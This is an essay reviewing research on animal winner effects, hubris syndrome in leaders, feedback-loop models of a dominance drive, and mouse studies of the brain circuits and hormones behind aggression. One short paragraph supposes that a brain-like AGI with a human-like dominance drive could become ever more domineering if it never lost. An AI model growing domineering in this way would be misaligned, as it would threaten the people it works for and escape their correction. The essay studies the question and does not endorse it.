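# Winner effects and hubris syndrome: does winning make dominance escalate?

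## What are winner effects and hubris syndrome, and when does a feedback loop escalate?

A winner effect is an increase in the chance of winning a contest, caused by having won an earlier one. Biologists have reported winner effects in species from crickets to mice, as well as loser effects, in which one defeat makes the next more likely. Hubris syndrome is a proposed personality change in which people become overconfident, reckless and contemptuous of others while holding power. Both ideas share the claim that success strengthens the drive that produced it. The evidence for winner effects comes largely from animal experiments, while the evidence for hubris syndrome comes mainly from studies of political lives.

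A simple animal example comes from the mangrove killifish, a small hermaphroditic fish. In *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser*, Lan and Hsu (2011) randomly assigned wins and losses by matching each fish with a smaller habitual loser or a larger habitual winner. The day after a win, the fish met an opponent of its own size with no such recent experience. Among fish that had lost a fight a month before, the recent winners were more likely than their opponents to display first, to attack first and to win contests that stopped short of a physical fight. Random assignment matters because an animal that wins twice in the wild may simply have been stronger both times.

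The human case is Margaret Thatcher, British prime minister from 1979 to 1990. David Owen, a former neurologist and foreign secretary, named hubris syndrome and counts her among its examples. According to the Maudsley Philosophy Group's *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (2013), which summarises a study of prime ministers' language, the signs first appeared in the celebrations after the Falklands war, subsided, possibly under the influence of her deputy, William Whitelaw, and grew after he resigned. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010), Owen also describes Whitelaw as a check on her until he left the Cabinet, two years before her own MPs ousted her. Her case can't establish that victory caused these signs, because we can't observe how she would have behaved if she had lost the war.

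In animals, according to the encyclopedia entry *Winner and Loser Effects* (2022), victory brings hormonal changes that act as positive feedback and increase the motivation to enter further contests. Descriptions of hubris syndrome in leaders vary, and I think the variation is important. *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and Forgács, 2022) describes a disorder that leaders may acquire because they succeed. Owen (2008), in *Hubris syndrome*, ties it to power itself and considers it more likely the longer a person exercises power and the greater that power is. Garrard (2018), in *Frontotemporal Dementia*, writes of authority that is successful, unchallenged or both. But a prime minister whom nobody challenges is not winning any contests, so long tenure could change a person in a way that has little to do with a winner effect. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for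 inclusion in our classification systems*, proposes a definition under which the syndrome can arise from either substantial power or overwhelming success. As his title implies, the standard psychiatric manuals do not list the condition.

### Dominance, prestige and the drive to win

Dominance is priority over others that rests on force, threat or their submission. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich treat it as a relation between individuals. The same hen can dominate one neighbour and yield to another, although dominance often goes along with traits such as size. Prestige is standing that others grant freely because they admire someone or want to learn from them. People tend to fear and avoid a dominant person and to seek out a prestigious one.

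A person can have both prestige and dominance. Zeng and colleagues point out that someone who rises through admired skill may gain a coalition or an office, and with it the means to punish. Winning an election partly confers prestige, but it also gives the winner ways to dominate others.

Aggression is behaviour that threatens or inflicts harm. It is one way to gain dominance but a poor measure of it, since an animal at the top of a settled hierarchy may seldom need to fight. One explanation for why the others yield comes from evolutionary game theory. In the Hawk-Dove game, two players meet over a resource, and each either fights for all of it or accepts a peaceful division. If players can vary their behaviour, natural selection can favour using some difference between them, even an arbitrary one such as who arrived first, to decide who gets the resource. The outcome of an earlier fight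 can also decide this, so that both sides avoid fighting again.

The dominance drive is the motivation to win contests and obtain submission. It may be strong in a low-ranking animal and weak in a high-ranking one. Researchers have to infer the drive from behavior, and a winner effect alone is weak evidence of it. *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, a study of fighting cockroaches, describes two main explanations of the effect. Under the self-assessment hypothesis, a winner raises its estimate of its own fighting ability. Under the social-cue hypothesis, a winner gives off some signal that discourages rivals. Either could lead to a second victory without any increase in the animal's motivation to win.

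### Four things that can rise after a win

"Escalation" can refer to at least four different changes, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

The winner effect is an increase in an animal's chance of winning after a win. Because that chance cannot exceed 100%, an animal that already wins every contest cannot show a further winner effect in this strict sense, though it may still be changing in other ways.

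Readiness to attack is how soon and how often an animal starts a fight. Lan and Hsu measured it by which fish displayed or attacked first and how long it took to do so. A win or loss the previous day changed how the fish began a contest but had no significant effect on how long escalated fights lasted.

Intensity covers how far a fight escalates and how long it lasts. Rillich and Stevenson (2011) measured both in crickets in *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*. They gave inexperienced crickets two opponents that retreated without fighting, then paired these winners with one another. Their fights lasted a median of 10 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for fights between inexperienced crickets.

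The fourth change is in the range of targets, the set of individuals that an animal will attack. *Sexual Dimorphism in Aggression* describes experiments in which electrical stimulation of one region of the hypothalamus made rats attack males, females and even mice. Stimulation rather than victory caused these attacks, but they show that aggression can extend beyond the usual rivals. In people, the corresponding change would be that a leader who started by fighting opponents came to treat colleagues as opponents too. People probably have this change most in mind when they call someone domineering, and a count of fights won does not capture it.

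### When a loop settles and when it runs away

Feedback is positive when an output increases the input that produced it, and negative when the output reduces that input, as when a warm room makes a thermostat switch off the heating. Whether positive feedback leads to runaway growth depends on the loop gain, which is how much of a change comes back after one turn of the loop.

Let x be the strength of the dominance drive before a contest, c the amount that each win adds regardless of x, and g the loop gain. Then

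x(next) = c + g·x

If c = 1 and the drive x starts at zero, then with g = 0.5 it rises to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and settles at 2 because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. For any g between zero and one, the resting level is c/(1 − g), and each turn multiplies the remaining distance from that level by g. A drive that starts too high falls towards the same level. With g = 0.5, it falls from 10 to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2. With g = 1.1 and a start at zero, the drive rises to 1, 2.1 and 3.31, and grows without limit because each step is larger than the last.

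| Loop gain | After 1 win | After 3 wins | After 10 wins | After 50 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.71 | 6.51 | 9.95 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 3.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 3.31 | 15.94 | 1,163.91 |

After three wins, a gain of 0.9 and a gain of 1.1 produce similar results, which an observer could easily fail to tell apart in noisy behaviour. After fifty wins, the results differ more than a hundredfold. An experiment with three or four fights can therefore record a steady rise without showing whether the rise would have stopped.

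The gain is the share of drive that persists from one contest to the next plus the drive that returns through the wins it made possible. Suppose that half the drive fades between contests and that each unit of drive adds 0.2 units through winning. The gain is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the drive settles at about 3.3 instead of the 2 it would reach without this feedback. The feedback raises the resting level, but the drive would have no resting level only if the feedback replaced everything that fades. The time between contests also matters, because a longer gap allows more fading.

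A setpoint is a level to which the drive returns, or at which it stops rising. A ratchet is a process in which each win raises the drive and nothing brings it back down. In the recurrence, a gain below one gives a setpoint and a gain of exactly one gives a pure ratchet; above one, the drive also amplifies itself. A setpoint and a ratchet are hard to distinguish during a winning streak, because a drive below its setpoint also rises with every win. They are easier to distinguish when the winning stops and c falls to zero, because the drive then halves at each turn if the gain is 0.5 but stays at the same level if the gain is one. Owen's view is that the symptoms of hubris syndrome usually abate once a leader loses power. If correct, this would fit a setpoint better than a ratchet.

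Real gains are unlikely to be constant. A loop could have a gain of 1.1 while the drive is weak and 0.8 once it is strong, in which case the drive would grow and then level out. Limits can also restrain behaviour without weakening the drive. Zeng and colleagues describe how subordinates limit a dominant animal by withholding help or leaving the group, and an animal under that pressure might behave mildly even though its drive hasn't changed.

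### Hormones, neurons and rewards

Testosterone is a steroid hormone that in males comes mostly from the testes. The brain controls its production, and it acts on the brain in turn. In 1990, the biologist John Wingfield and colleagues proposed the challenge hypothesis, which holds that testosterone rises in response to social challenge and supports aggression. Oliveira and Oliveira (2014), in *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain*, describe the hypothesis's three testosterone levels. Level A is the baseline outside the breeding season, level B is the higher baseline that breeding requires, and level C is the physiological maximum, which a male may approach briefly when, for example, a rival enters his territory. Wingfield and colleagues developed the hypothesis mainly from birds, and Archer (2006), in *Testosterone and human aggression*, examined its extension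 to people.

*Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge*, a study of wild geladas, notes that the original version of the hypothesis did not separate a rise in preparation for challenges from a rise in response to one. Oliveira and Oliveira report that, across species, the size of the seasonal change does not predict the response to a staged intrusion, and they advise treating the two as separate phenomena.

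The sociologist Allan Mazur's biosocial model describes a feedback loop in which winning raises testosterone, losing lowers it, and testosterone promotes the pursuit of status. The challenge hypothesis alone does not describe this loop, because a challenge can raise testosterone whoever wins.

Dopamine, a chemical messenger between neurons, plays a large part in motivation and learning. A reward here is an outcome that makes an animal more likely to repeat what led to it. Researchers can test whether a treatment is rewarding by checking whether an animal comes to prefer the place where it received the treatment. In *The challenge hypothesis revisited*, Marler and Trainor (2020) report that brief pulses of testosterone produce this preference in California mice and other rodents. They also cite evidence from mice that the pathways that control how intense aggression is are separable from those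 that make it rewarding. An animal might therefore become more eager to seek fights without fighting any harder.

Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after repeated activity. It could make the effect of a win last into much later contests, long after the pulse of hormone has passed, and so raise the gain of the feedback loop.

Reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, serves as a learning signal. Suppose a win is worth 1, an animal expects 0, and it corrects its expectation by half the error each time. The expectation rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the error shrinks from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. This is the same recurrence as before, with c and g both equal to 0.5, and it settles at 1. After a long run of victories, a win is still worth 1 but the error is close to 0. Whether dominance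 escalates therefore depends largely on whether the dominance drive grows with the reward or with the error.

### The agent that never loses

Most animals and politicians lose sometimes, and the recurrence can represent a defeat as a negative value of c. With a gain of 1 and equal numbers of wins and losses of the same size, the drive ends where it began. If wins keep outnumbering losses, say by two to one, the drive climbs without limit, and it climbs faster if there are no losses. With a gain of 0.5, even a perfect record takes the drive no higher than 2. With a gain of 1.1, defeats have to come early to lower the drive. If each loss subtracts 1, a loss no longer lowers a drive above 10, because the loop adds more than the loss subtracts.

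An agent with a human-like dominance drive might become ever more domineering if it never lost. An undefeated animal or an autocrat comes close to that condition, and a brain-like AGI (a hypothetical general artificial intelligence that learns as the human brain does, from a built-in reward function) might meet it fully. Whether such an agent would escalate depends on what besides defeat lowers the drive, and on which of the four kinds of escalation the drive contributes to.

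## Does winning a fight make an animal more likely to win the next one?

In many species it does, but counting repeat winners can't show this, because a strong animal may win twice even if winning changes nothing.

Such a count can be very misleading. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the stronger animal always wins and experience has no effect. A researcher pairs two animals at random, then sets the winner against a third chosen at random. The earlier winner loses only if the newcomer is the strongest of the three, so it wins two thirds of the time. If the researcher sets the winner of one random pair against the loser of another, the earlier winner loses only when both animals in its own pair are weaker than both animals in the other. That happens one time in six, so the earlier winner wins 83% of the time.

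Bégin, Beaugrand and Zayan (1996), in *Selecting dominants and subordinates at conflict outcome*, also report that prior winners defeat prior losers more than 83% of the time through statistical selection. They conclude that choosing animals by the outcome of an earlier conflict mixes the effect of experience with that of selection, not that experience has no effect.

### Self-selection and random assignment

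Bégin and colleagues criticise self-selection, in which the researcher stages fights between roughly equal animals and retests the winners. The alternative is random assignment, which Lan and Hsu used with killifish. The researcher decides by lot which animals will win and rigs the first fight through the choice of opponent, so the future winners and losers start out equally strong on average. Each then meets an inexperienced opponent of its own size, which it should beat half the time if the first fight had no effect. If the assigned winners do better than that, something in the rigged fight must have caused it.

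In practice the two designs overlap, and Beaugrand and Goulet (2000) describe them as the extremes of a single continuum. For example, Lerena, Antunes and Taborsky (2021), in *The interplay between winner–loser effects and social rank in cooperatively breeding vertebrates*, assigned wins and losses in a cichlid from Lake Tanganyika by pairing each test fish with an opponent only 2 to 3 mm smaller or larger. They dropped 18 of 72 trials because the result was the opposite of the one assigned. This removed some fish that had unexpectedly won from the loser group and some that had unexpectedly lost from the winner group, which reintroduced a little selection. They had planned for every fish to go through both treatments, which limits the effect of that selection. In the remaining trials, assigned winners won 16 of 24 later contests and assigned losers won 11 of 30.

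Rigging a fight also requires the researcher to know in advance which animal will win. *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* used self-selection because biologists know of no reliable way to predict fight outcomes in most flies of the family it studied.

### How large the effect is

*Winner and loser effects: a meta-analysis* (Yan, Smith and colleagues, 2024) pooled 168 effect sizes (study results converted to a common measure) from arachnids, crustaceans, fishes, insects, mammals and reptiles. Animals that had won a fight won about two thirds of their later fights, and animals that had lost one lost about two thirds of theirs.

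Pure selection also produces a rate of two thirds in the extreme case above, so the comparison between designs matters. Yan and colleagues found no significant difference between estimates from self-selection and estimates from random assignment. Selection can't explain a raised win rate under random assignment, so the winner effect looks real. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two designs give equal results, and Yan and colleagues still advise researchers to avoid self-selection.

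A recent winner that wins two thirds of its fights, rather than the baseline 50%, gains one extra win in every six fights. Body size can outweigh this advantage. In swordtail fish, Beaugrand, Payette and Goulet (1996) found that a size difference of 20 to 30% decided the contest regardless of the fish's earlier experience, while a difference of 10 to 20% reduced the advantage of an earlier victory.

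The two rates also allow a rough estimate of loop gain. Suppose that only the last fight matters, that every opponent is an equal with no recent fights, and that the chance of winning is two thirds after a win and one third after a loss. An animal that has just won then has a 66.7% chance of winning its next fight, a 55.6% chance of winning the one after that, and a 51.9% chance of winning the third. Its advantage over 50% shrinks to a third of its size with each fight, so the loop gain is one third. A winner effect of this size produces somewhat longer streaks than chance would, but not runaway escalation. The estimate covers only feedback through the chance of winning, so it doesn't show whether the effects of repeated wins accumulate within the animal, as they may in California mice. *Rats Benefit from Winner and Loser Effects* (Lehner, Rutte and Taborsky, 2011) reports that an earlier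 experiment on those mice found a significant winner effect only in males that had won three times.

### Sticklebacks, rats and crickets

Male sticklebacks defend territories, and a resident usually beats an intruder. In 1989, Bakker and colleagues used this to assign wins and losses at random. Smith and Dukas (2024), in *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*, explain that the experimenters gave a fish a win by putting another fish into its tank, or a loss by putting it into another resident's tank. Each fish then met an inexperienced opponent of its own size in a new tank. Of the winners, 65% won again, while all the losers lost again. The winner effect was much stronger in a 1983 stickleback experiment that used a similar method. Smith and Dukas (2024), in *Winner and loser effects in humans*, report that its winners won every later fight and its losers lost all but one.

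One weakness of the stickleback method is that the assigned winners had also just defended a home, while the assigned losers had just been strangers in another fish's home. In crickets, at least, occupying a shelter temporarily raises aggression even without a fight. The stickleback treatment may therefore have combined the effect of winning with the effect of having a home.

Lehner and colleagues avoided this problem with male wild-type Norway rats. They connected two cages by a transparent tube, released two rats in one cage and put a food pellet in the other. Twelve randomly chosen rats first met laboratory rats of the same weight from a strain known to fight poorly, and all won. Twenty minutes later each met an unfamiliar wild-type rat of its own weight that had no fighting experience. Eight won, one lost, and three encounters had no clear winner.

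Previous winners won eight of twelve encounters and lost one, with three undecided. The result is significant if the undecided encounters are left out (p = 0.040), but eight wins in twelve would not be unusual by chance. Across all twelve encounters, the previous winners were clearly more aggressive than their opponents, with a median of five aggressive acts against none. Ten other rats first lost to slightly heavier previous winners, and all ten then lost to inexperienced rats of their own weight.

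Rillich and Stevenson found that crickets that had won one fight beat inexperienced rivals in 73% of 49 fights. To measure escalation, they ran knockout tournaments, in which first-round winners fought one another and the winners of those fights met in a third round. They scored each fight from 0 (the crickets avoid each other) to 6 (they grapple and bite).

| Time between fights | Median length, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
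|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 7 seconds | 6 seconds | 5 seconds |

With five minutes between fights, intensity rose too, and nearly all third-round fights reached level 6. With twenty minutes between fights, neither length nor intensity changed significantly.

Rillich and Stevenson conclude that selection can't explain the escalation. Only a quarter of the crickets in a knockout tournament reach the third round, and those that do may have been unusually aggressive from the start. But the slower tournament selected its finalists in the same way, and an unusually aggressive cricket would still be so twenty minutes later. The slower tournament had 18 third-round fights, compared with 51 in the faster one, so a small effect would have been harder to detect. Even so, its third-round fights were significantly shorter and less intense.

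In the crickets, the loop gain also depends on the time between fights. When fights are five minutes apart, enough of the change from one win remains for the next win to build on it, but after twenty minutes almost none remains. It is unknown whether fights five minutes apart would have kept escalating in a fourth or fifth round. The intensity score could not have measured any further increase, because the third round had already reached the top of the scale.

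It isn't clear that the win itself is necessary. In another cricket experiment, Rillich and Stevenson twice separated the fighters after four seconds, before either had won. In their next contest, these crickets fought for a median of 11 seconds, more than twice as long as inexperienced ones, though not significantly more intensely. Dijkstra (2011) let male cichlids attack their own reflection, so the fight was never resolved. They were then more likely to beat a male of the same size that had not faced a mirror. If fighting alone can raise aggression, contests rather than victories could drive a feedback loop, and an animal whose rivals always gave way at once would miss part of the stimulus.

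### Duration and the greater weight of defeat

Estimates of how long a winner effect lasts vary widely. Rillich and Stevenson cite about an hour in jumping spiders and sunfish, and two to six days in rodents. For crickets, they cite earlier work that found one to six hours, much longer than their own tournaments suggest. A defeat depresses a cricket's aggression for hours.

Biologists generally describe loser effects as stronger and longer lasting than winner effects. *Aggressive interactions and inter-contest interval* (Bartolomeo, Dugatkin and Chase, 1994) treated the loser effect as relatively well understood, while studies disagreed on whether the winner effect existed. Lerena and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis in which a win nearly doubled an animal's chances in the next contest and a loss cut them to less than a fifth. If "chances" means odds, a winner would beat an equal opponent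 just under two thirds of the time, and a loser would do so less than one time in six.

Part of the reason may be that fights usually end when one animal gives up. A discouraged animal can lose by retreating at once, but a confident one can't win until its opponent yields. Tiredness could also add to a loser effect when the second fight follows soon after the first, as Lehner and colleagues acknowledge for their rats, but it can't explain why winners do better.

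The asymmetry is not universal. The newer meta-analysis by Yan and colleagues gives a rate of about two thirds for both winners and losers. In mangrove killifish, *The winner and loser effect: integrating multiple experiences* found no difference in strength between the two effects, and both lasted at least 48 hours. The study of flies, subtitled *when losers learn to win*, reports that contest experience made males more aggressive even when they had lost.

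Where the asymmetry does hold, it limits how far wins alone can escalate dominance. As an invented example, suppose that each win adds 1 to an animal's dominance drive and each loss subtracts 1, and that a fifth of a win's effect but four fifths of a loss's effect carries over from one contest to the next. An animal that alternates between winning and losing then has an average drive of about −1.9, while the drive of one that never loses settles at 1.25. Four fifths of that difference comes from the absence of defeats and only one fifth from the additional wins. Once the effects of old defeats have faded, further wins barely raise the drive.

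An animal could seem to have grown steadily more aggressive from winning when it had mostly stopped being held back. Experiments that compare winners only with losers can't distinguish between these explanations. They need to test both groups against inexperienced opponents or include an inexperienced control group, and this comparison sometimes changes the conclusion. Lehner and colleagues describe an older experiment with albino rats in which losers showed hardly any aggression towards inexperienced rats, while winners were no more aggressive than the inexperienced rats they met.

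Limited evidence also suggests that a win has less effect on an animal that has won before. In Lan and Hsu's killifish, a win or loss on the previous day had more influence on fish that had lost a month earlier than on fish that had won. Hsu, Earley and Wolf (2006), in *Modulation of aggressive behaviour by fighting experience*, adopt the self-assessment explanation, under which a win should matter less to an animal that already expects to win. Perkes and Laskowski (2025), in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, formalize this idea.

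### Winning more without fighting more

After their second encounter, the rats in the winning group met another laboratory rat, so Lehner and colleagues could compare each rat's behaviour before and after it had a winning record. They excluded one rat that had lost in between. The other eleven all won. These rats attacked sooner than in their first encounter, with a median of two aggressive acts in the first two minutes, up from none. Their aggression had peaked only after five minutes in the first encounter, but this time it declined almost immediately, and they were less aggressive overall.

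The opponents of previous winners also gave in earlier. Defeated rats make ultrasonic calls at about 22 kHz, and the opponents made 306 of these calls in the first fifteen minutes, compared with 82 in the first encounter. In the last fifteen minutes they made 172, compared with 381 in the first encounter. Previous winners seem to have won quickly and then stopped fighting. In *Adaptive significance of winner and loser effects*, Smith and Dukas propose that a winner's assertive behaviour may deter opponents in this way, which would spare the winner a longer fight.

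Tiredness may have contributed to the fall in aggression, since the rats had already had two 45-minute encounters that day, but it would not explain the faster start. So a winner effect can increase readiness to attack even as overall aggression falls.

Other species behave differently. *The winner and loser effect: What fighting behaviours are influenced?* found that winning made killifish more likely to retaliate when attacked and to escalate a confrontation to a physical fight. In Lerena and colleagues' cichlids, the assigned winners also escalated more often and showed more overt aggression than the losers.

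There is less evidence on whether winners take on a wider range of targets. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, researchers gave male mosquitofish a win or a loss and then recorded whether they would leave a start area. Winners were more likely than losers to leave when a rival was in the way, but not when a juvenile was. The difference may have come from timid losers as much as from bold winners.

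## What changes in the brain and hormones of an animal that keeps winning?

In male mice, repeated winning strengthens connections between neurons in at least two brain circuits. One helps a mouse hold its ground when a rival pushes against it, and another controls attack. Aggression towards weak opponents levels off within days, but much of it remains after the winning stops. Mice need dopamine to learn to fight, but not to keep fighting once they are experienced. Testosterone appears to help start the process.

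Most of these experiments use optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then control them through an optical fibre in the brain. Chemogenetics uses a drug instead of light. Both techniques let researchers produce the suspected cause of a winner effect directly, which gives stronger evidence than comparing the brains of winners and losers.

### Holding ground in the tube test

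In the tube test, two mice meet head-on in a tube too narrow for them to pass each other. They push and resist but don't need to bite, and the one that backs out loses. Choi, Jeong and Koo (2024), in *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior*, report that ranks in the tube closely match ranks in other contests, such as competing for a dry platform in a wet cage.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, identified neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, whose firing tracks a mouse's effort during a contest. According to Neuroscience News' *A Neural Switch for Becoming Alpha Male*, inhibiting these neurons with a drug made mice push less and retreat more within hours. Stimulating them with light made mice win immediately, with a 90% success rate against opponents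 that had previously dominated them. The stimulation did not affect motor performance or anxiety, so the mice probably didn't win by becoming stronger or calmer.

The next day, the researchers tested the mice without stimulation. All those with more than six stimulated wins kept their new rank, while most of those with fewer than five returned to their old one. These mice had been subordinates, so their later success can't be explained by their having always been stronger. But mice with more stimulated wins had also received more stimulation, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the wins or the stimulation made the new rank last.

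The lasting change seems to lie in the input to these neurons from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Choi and colleagues explain that a mouse rose in rank after high-frequency stimulation strengthened this input (long-term potentiation) and fell after low-frequency stimulation weakened it (long-term depression). Zhou and colleagues also found that this circuit underlies the transfer of dominance from one kind of contest to another that the mouse has never practised.

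The effect of a few wins mostly faded by the next day, while the effect of several did not, with the threshold at five or six. The loop gain, or how strongly each win promotes further winning, may have risen as wins accumulated, since a constant gain would not produce this threshold. But rank can't show runaway growth because it has a maximum.

In *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit* (2025), Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues studied the same part of the thalamus in male mice that lived alone and had never met. The mice spent about a week visiting one another's home cages, where they could fight, and then about a week competing in tube tests. A highly excitable type of thalamic neuron was about five times as common in top-ranked mice as in the others. The thalamus also received stronger excitatory input from the orbitofrontal cortex in top-ranked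 mice, and stronger inhibitory input from the basal forebrain in lower-ranked mice.

The thalamus also sends signals to the caudal anterior cingulate cortex. Winners have more activity than losers in the main output neurons of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex but less in those of the cingulate. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the higher prefrontal activity might encourage a mouse to approach a rival and the lower cingulate activity might dull its sense of threat. They recorded from mice whose ranks had already formed, so some of the differences may have existed before the ranks did. They acknowledge this possibility for the gene *Trpm3*, which makes thalamic neurons more excitable and is more active in top-ranked mice.

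Destroying this part of the thalamus before the mice met made their ranks unstable, but destroying it after the hierarchy formed did not. The damage did not affect aggression in the home-cage fights, and a mouse's probability of attacking did not predict its rank in the tube. High-ranking mice showed less defensive behaviour, such as avoidance. A mouse could therefore rise in rank by retreating less, without becoming more aggressive.

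These experiments also challenge any model that treats the dominance drive as one number. When second-ranked mice beat a lower-ranked rival, 49% of their recorded cingulate neurons became less active and 29% became more active. When the same mice lost to the top-ranked male, 27% became less active and 42% became more active. So a large part of the pattern depends on the opponent. Losing may also work through partly separate mechanisms, since Neuroscience News' *Social Brain* describes an experiment in which removing certain neurons from the striatum abolished the loser effect in male mice but left the winner effect intact.

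Part of a top mouse's advantage may come from social cues in its urine rather than from its brain. Nelson and colleagues dabbed urine from top-ranked males onto bottom-ranked ones, which then performed better in 66% of trials. This supports the social-cue explanation of the winner effect.

### Strengthening the attack circuit

Activating certain neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, makes even an inexperienced mouse attack. Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020), in *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*, studied how winning changes these neurons. They housed male mice alone and put a smaller, subordinate male into each one's cage on five consecutive days. Most residents began to attack sooner and for longer, until their aggression levelled off on the fourth and fifth days.

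In these mice, an input to the hypothalamus from the amygdala region became stronger. Stagkourakis and colleagues also used light to strengthen this input on three consecutive days in mice with no social experience. On the fourth day, these mice attacked sooner, more often and for longer than controls, so strengthening the input can make a mouse more aggressive even if it has never won a fight.

In other groups of eight mice, they also altered the input after each daily fight. By the third day, mice given the extra strengthening spent about 20% of each trial being aggressive, compared with 11% for controls. By the fifth day, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Weakening the input largely cancelled the effect of winning, and those mice were not significantly more aggressive on the fifth day than on the first.

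This pattern follows the same arithmetic as learning from reward prediction errors. If aggression starts at zero with a ceiling of 20, and each win closes half the remaining gap, it rises to 10, 15 and 17.5 over three wins. If each win closes three quarters of the gap, it rises to 15, 18.75 and 19.7. The extra strengthening has the same effect as the larger share, making aggression rise faster toward the same ceiling. If aggression changes only after a contest, an animal that stops fighting keeps the aggression it has gained.

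A month after the first fight, the mice still fought for longer than they had on the first day, although they no longer attacked significantly sooner. Some aggression remained elevated for up to three months, the longest period tested. Their aggression rose as they won, reached a setpoint, and then fell only partly, if at all, when they stopped winning.

The upper limit on aggression may come partly from the test, because a mouse can attack a small, submissive intruder only so much. Stagkourakis and colleagues checked this on the sixth day by putting the mice in an unfamiliar arena with a larger male from another strain. Mice that had received artificial strengthening as well as winning fights spent about 13% of the trial being aggressive, compared with 3% for mice that had only won fights (p = 0.039). So animals that behave alike towards an easy opponent can still differ in their drive to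 attack. But because this difference required artificial strengthening on top of winning, the result doesn't show that winning alone would have the same effect.

Caltech's *How Aggression Leads to More Aggression* reports that a mouse that has won repeatedly ignores its opponent's signals of submission. Lehner and colleagues' rats became less aggressive overall once their opponents gave in sooner. If winning makes an animal respond less to surrender, it weakens one of the things that normally stop a fight.

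About a quarter of the mice did not respond to this training, even though all the mice were inbred and genetically almost identical. The non-responders never attacked and therefore never won, so the experiment can't show how winning would have affected them. When the researchers potentiated the same input in slices of brain tissue, the effect disappeared within 20 minutes in non-responders but lasted in aggressive mice. An animal in which each change fades that quickly would have a low loop gain.

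### From the first win to the tenth day

In a 2024 *Cell* study, Dayu Lin and her colleagues at New York University followed winners for longer. According to NYU's description of the study's data, *Artificial Triggering of the Plasticity Cascade in VMHvl Cells Enhances Aggression*, the researchers put a non-aggressive male into the resident mouse's cage for ten minutes each day. The resident won if it attacked and the intruder fled and submitted. The researchers compared mice after one, five and ten days of winning.

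The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies* reports that after one day of winning, neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus had more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that receive signals, than those of inexperienced mice. After five days, the neurons had still more spines and stronger input from the amygdala. They also received more spontaneous signals, partly because of new local connections within the hypothalamus.

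After ten days of winning, both the number of spines and the spontaneous signalling had returned to the level of inexperienced mice, but the winners still had more mushroom spines, which have a broad head with room for more receptors. Unlike mice that had won for fewer days, they attacked unfamiliar opponents faster than familiar ones. A week of isolation did not make them less aggressive. Lin describes aggression at this stage as "a trait of the animal".

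The timing explains why Lin's group had not found the increase in spontaneous signalling that Stagkourakis and colleagues reported after five days. The increase was gone by the tenth day. An experimenter who measured only on the fifth day might expect the brain changes to keep accumulating, but might miss most of them by measuring only on the tenth.

The comparison has a selection problem, because the researchers analysed only mice that attacked and won consistently. Mice in the ten-day group had to pass this test ten times, rather than once as in the one-day group, so they may have been unusually aggressive from the start. Selection is less likely to explain the sequence of brain changes, because the researchers could also produce or block these changes. Activating the amygdala and hypothalamus together temporarily increased the number of spines, strengthened the connection and raised aggression.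 Inactivating the circuit prevented the later changes, including the mushroom spines.

Lin suggests that the two stages evolved because a single win may be luck, so its effect should fade, while a long series of wins is good evidence that the animal fights well. This fits the self-assessment hypothesis. The ten-day results show aggression becoming more stable and spreading to strangers, but that doesn't mean it keeps growing. Mice that win for weeks, some of which develop pathological aggression, provide a separate test of whether it does.

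### Dopamine in novices and experts

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin's group also examined how mice learn to fight, focusing on dopamine-releasing cells in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain. An unofficial summary, fmread's *Experience-Dependent Dopamine Modulation of Male Aggression*, defines novices as mice with less than three days of attack experience and experts as mice that had won on eight consecutive days.

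Boosting the dopamine cells made novices attack for twice as long as usual, and blocking them stopped novices from fighting at all, according to a university announcement reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The study's abstract, which appears in Polan's *Dopamine Drives Aggression Learning in Males*, describes the same cells as ineffective in expert aggressors. When the researchers then prevented the cells from releasing dopamine into the lateral septum, another region that regulates aggression, novices never learned to fight, but experienced males kept fighting, according to NYU Langone's *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs*.

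*Dopamine promotes aggression in mice* (Mahadevia, Saha and colleagues, 2021) had already linked aggression to the dopamine pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the lateral septum. *Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems* describes separate work in which two drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced aggression in male mice with two days of fighting experience, but not at the same doses in mice with 20 days of experience.

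Removing the dopamine burst that came with each fight did not stop the expert mice from attacking, presumably because the learning had left lasting changes in other connections, such as those in the hypothalamus. If so, removing the reward for winning would prevent new learning but leave the old habit in place, at least for a while. The potentiation experiments suggest that reversing the habit requires weakening those connections.

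The same result also counts against runaway escalation. If boosting the dopamine cells no longer makes an expert more aggressive, then extra reward no longer strengthens this part of the loop. An expert already attacks quickly and for a long time, so a ceiling in the test could hide an increase. It could not hide a decrease, so the finding that blocking the cells doesn't make an expert less aggressive is more informative.

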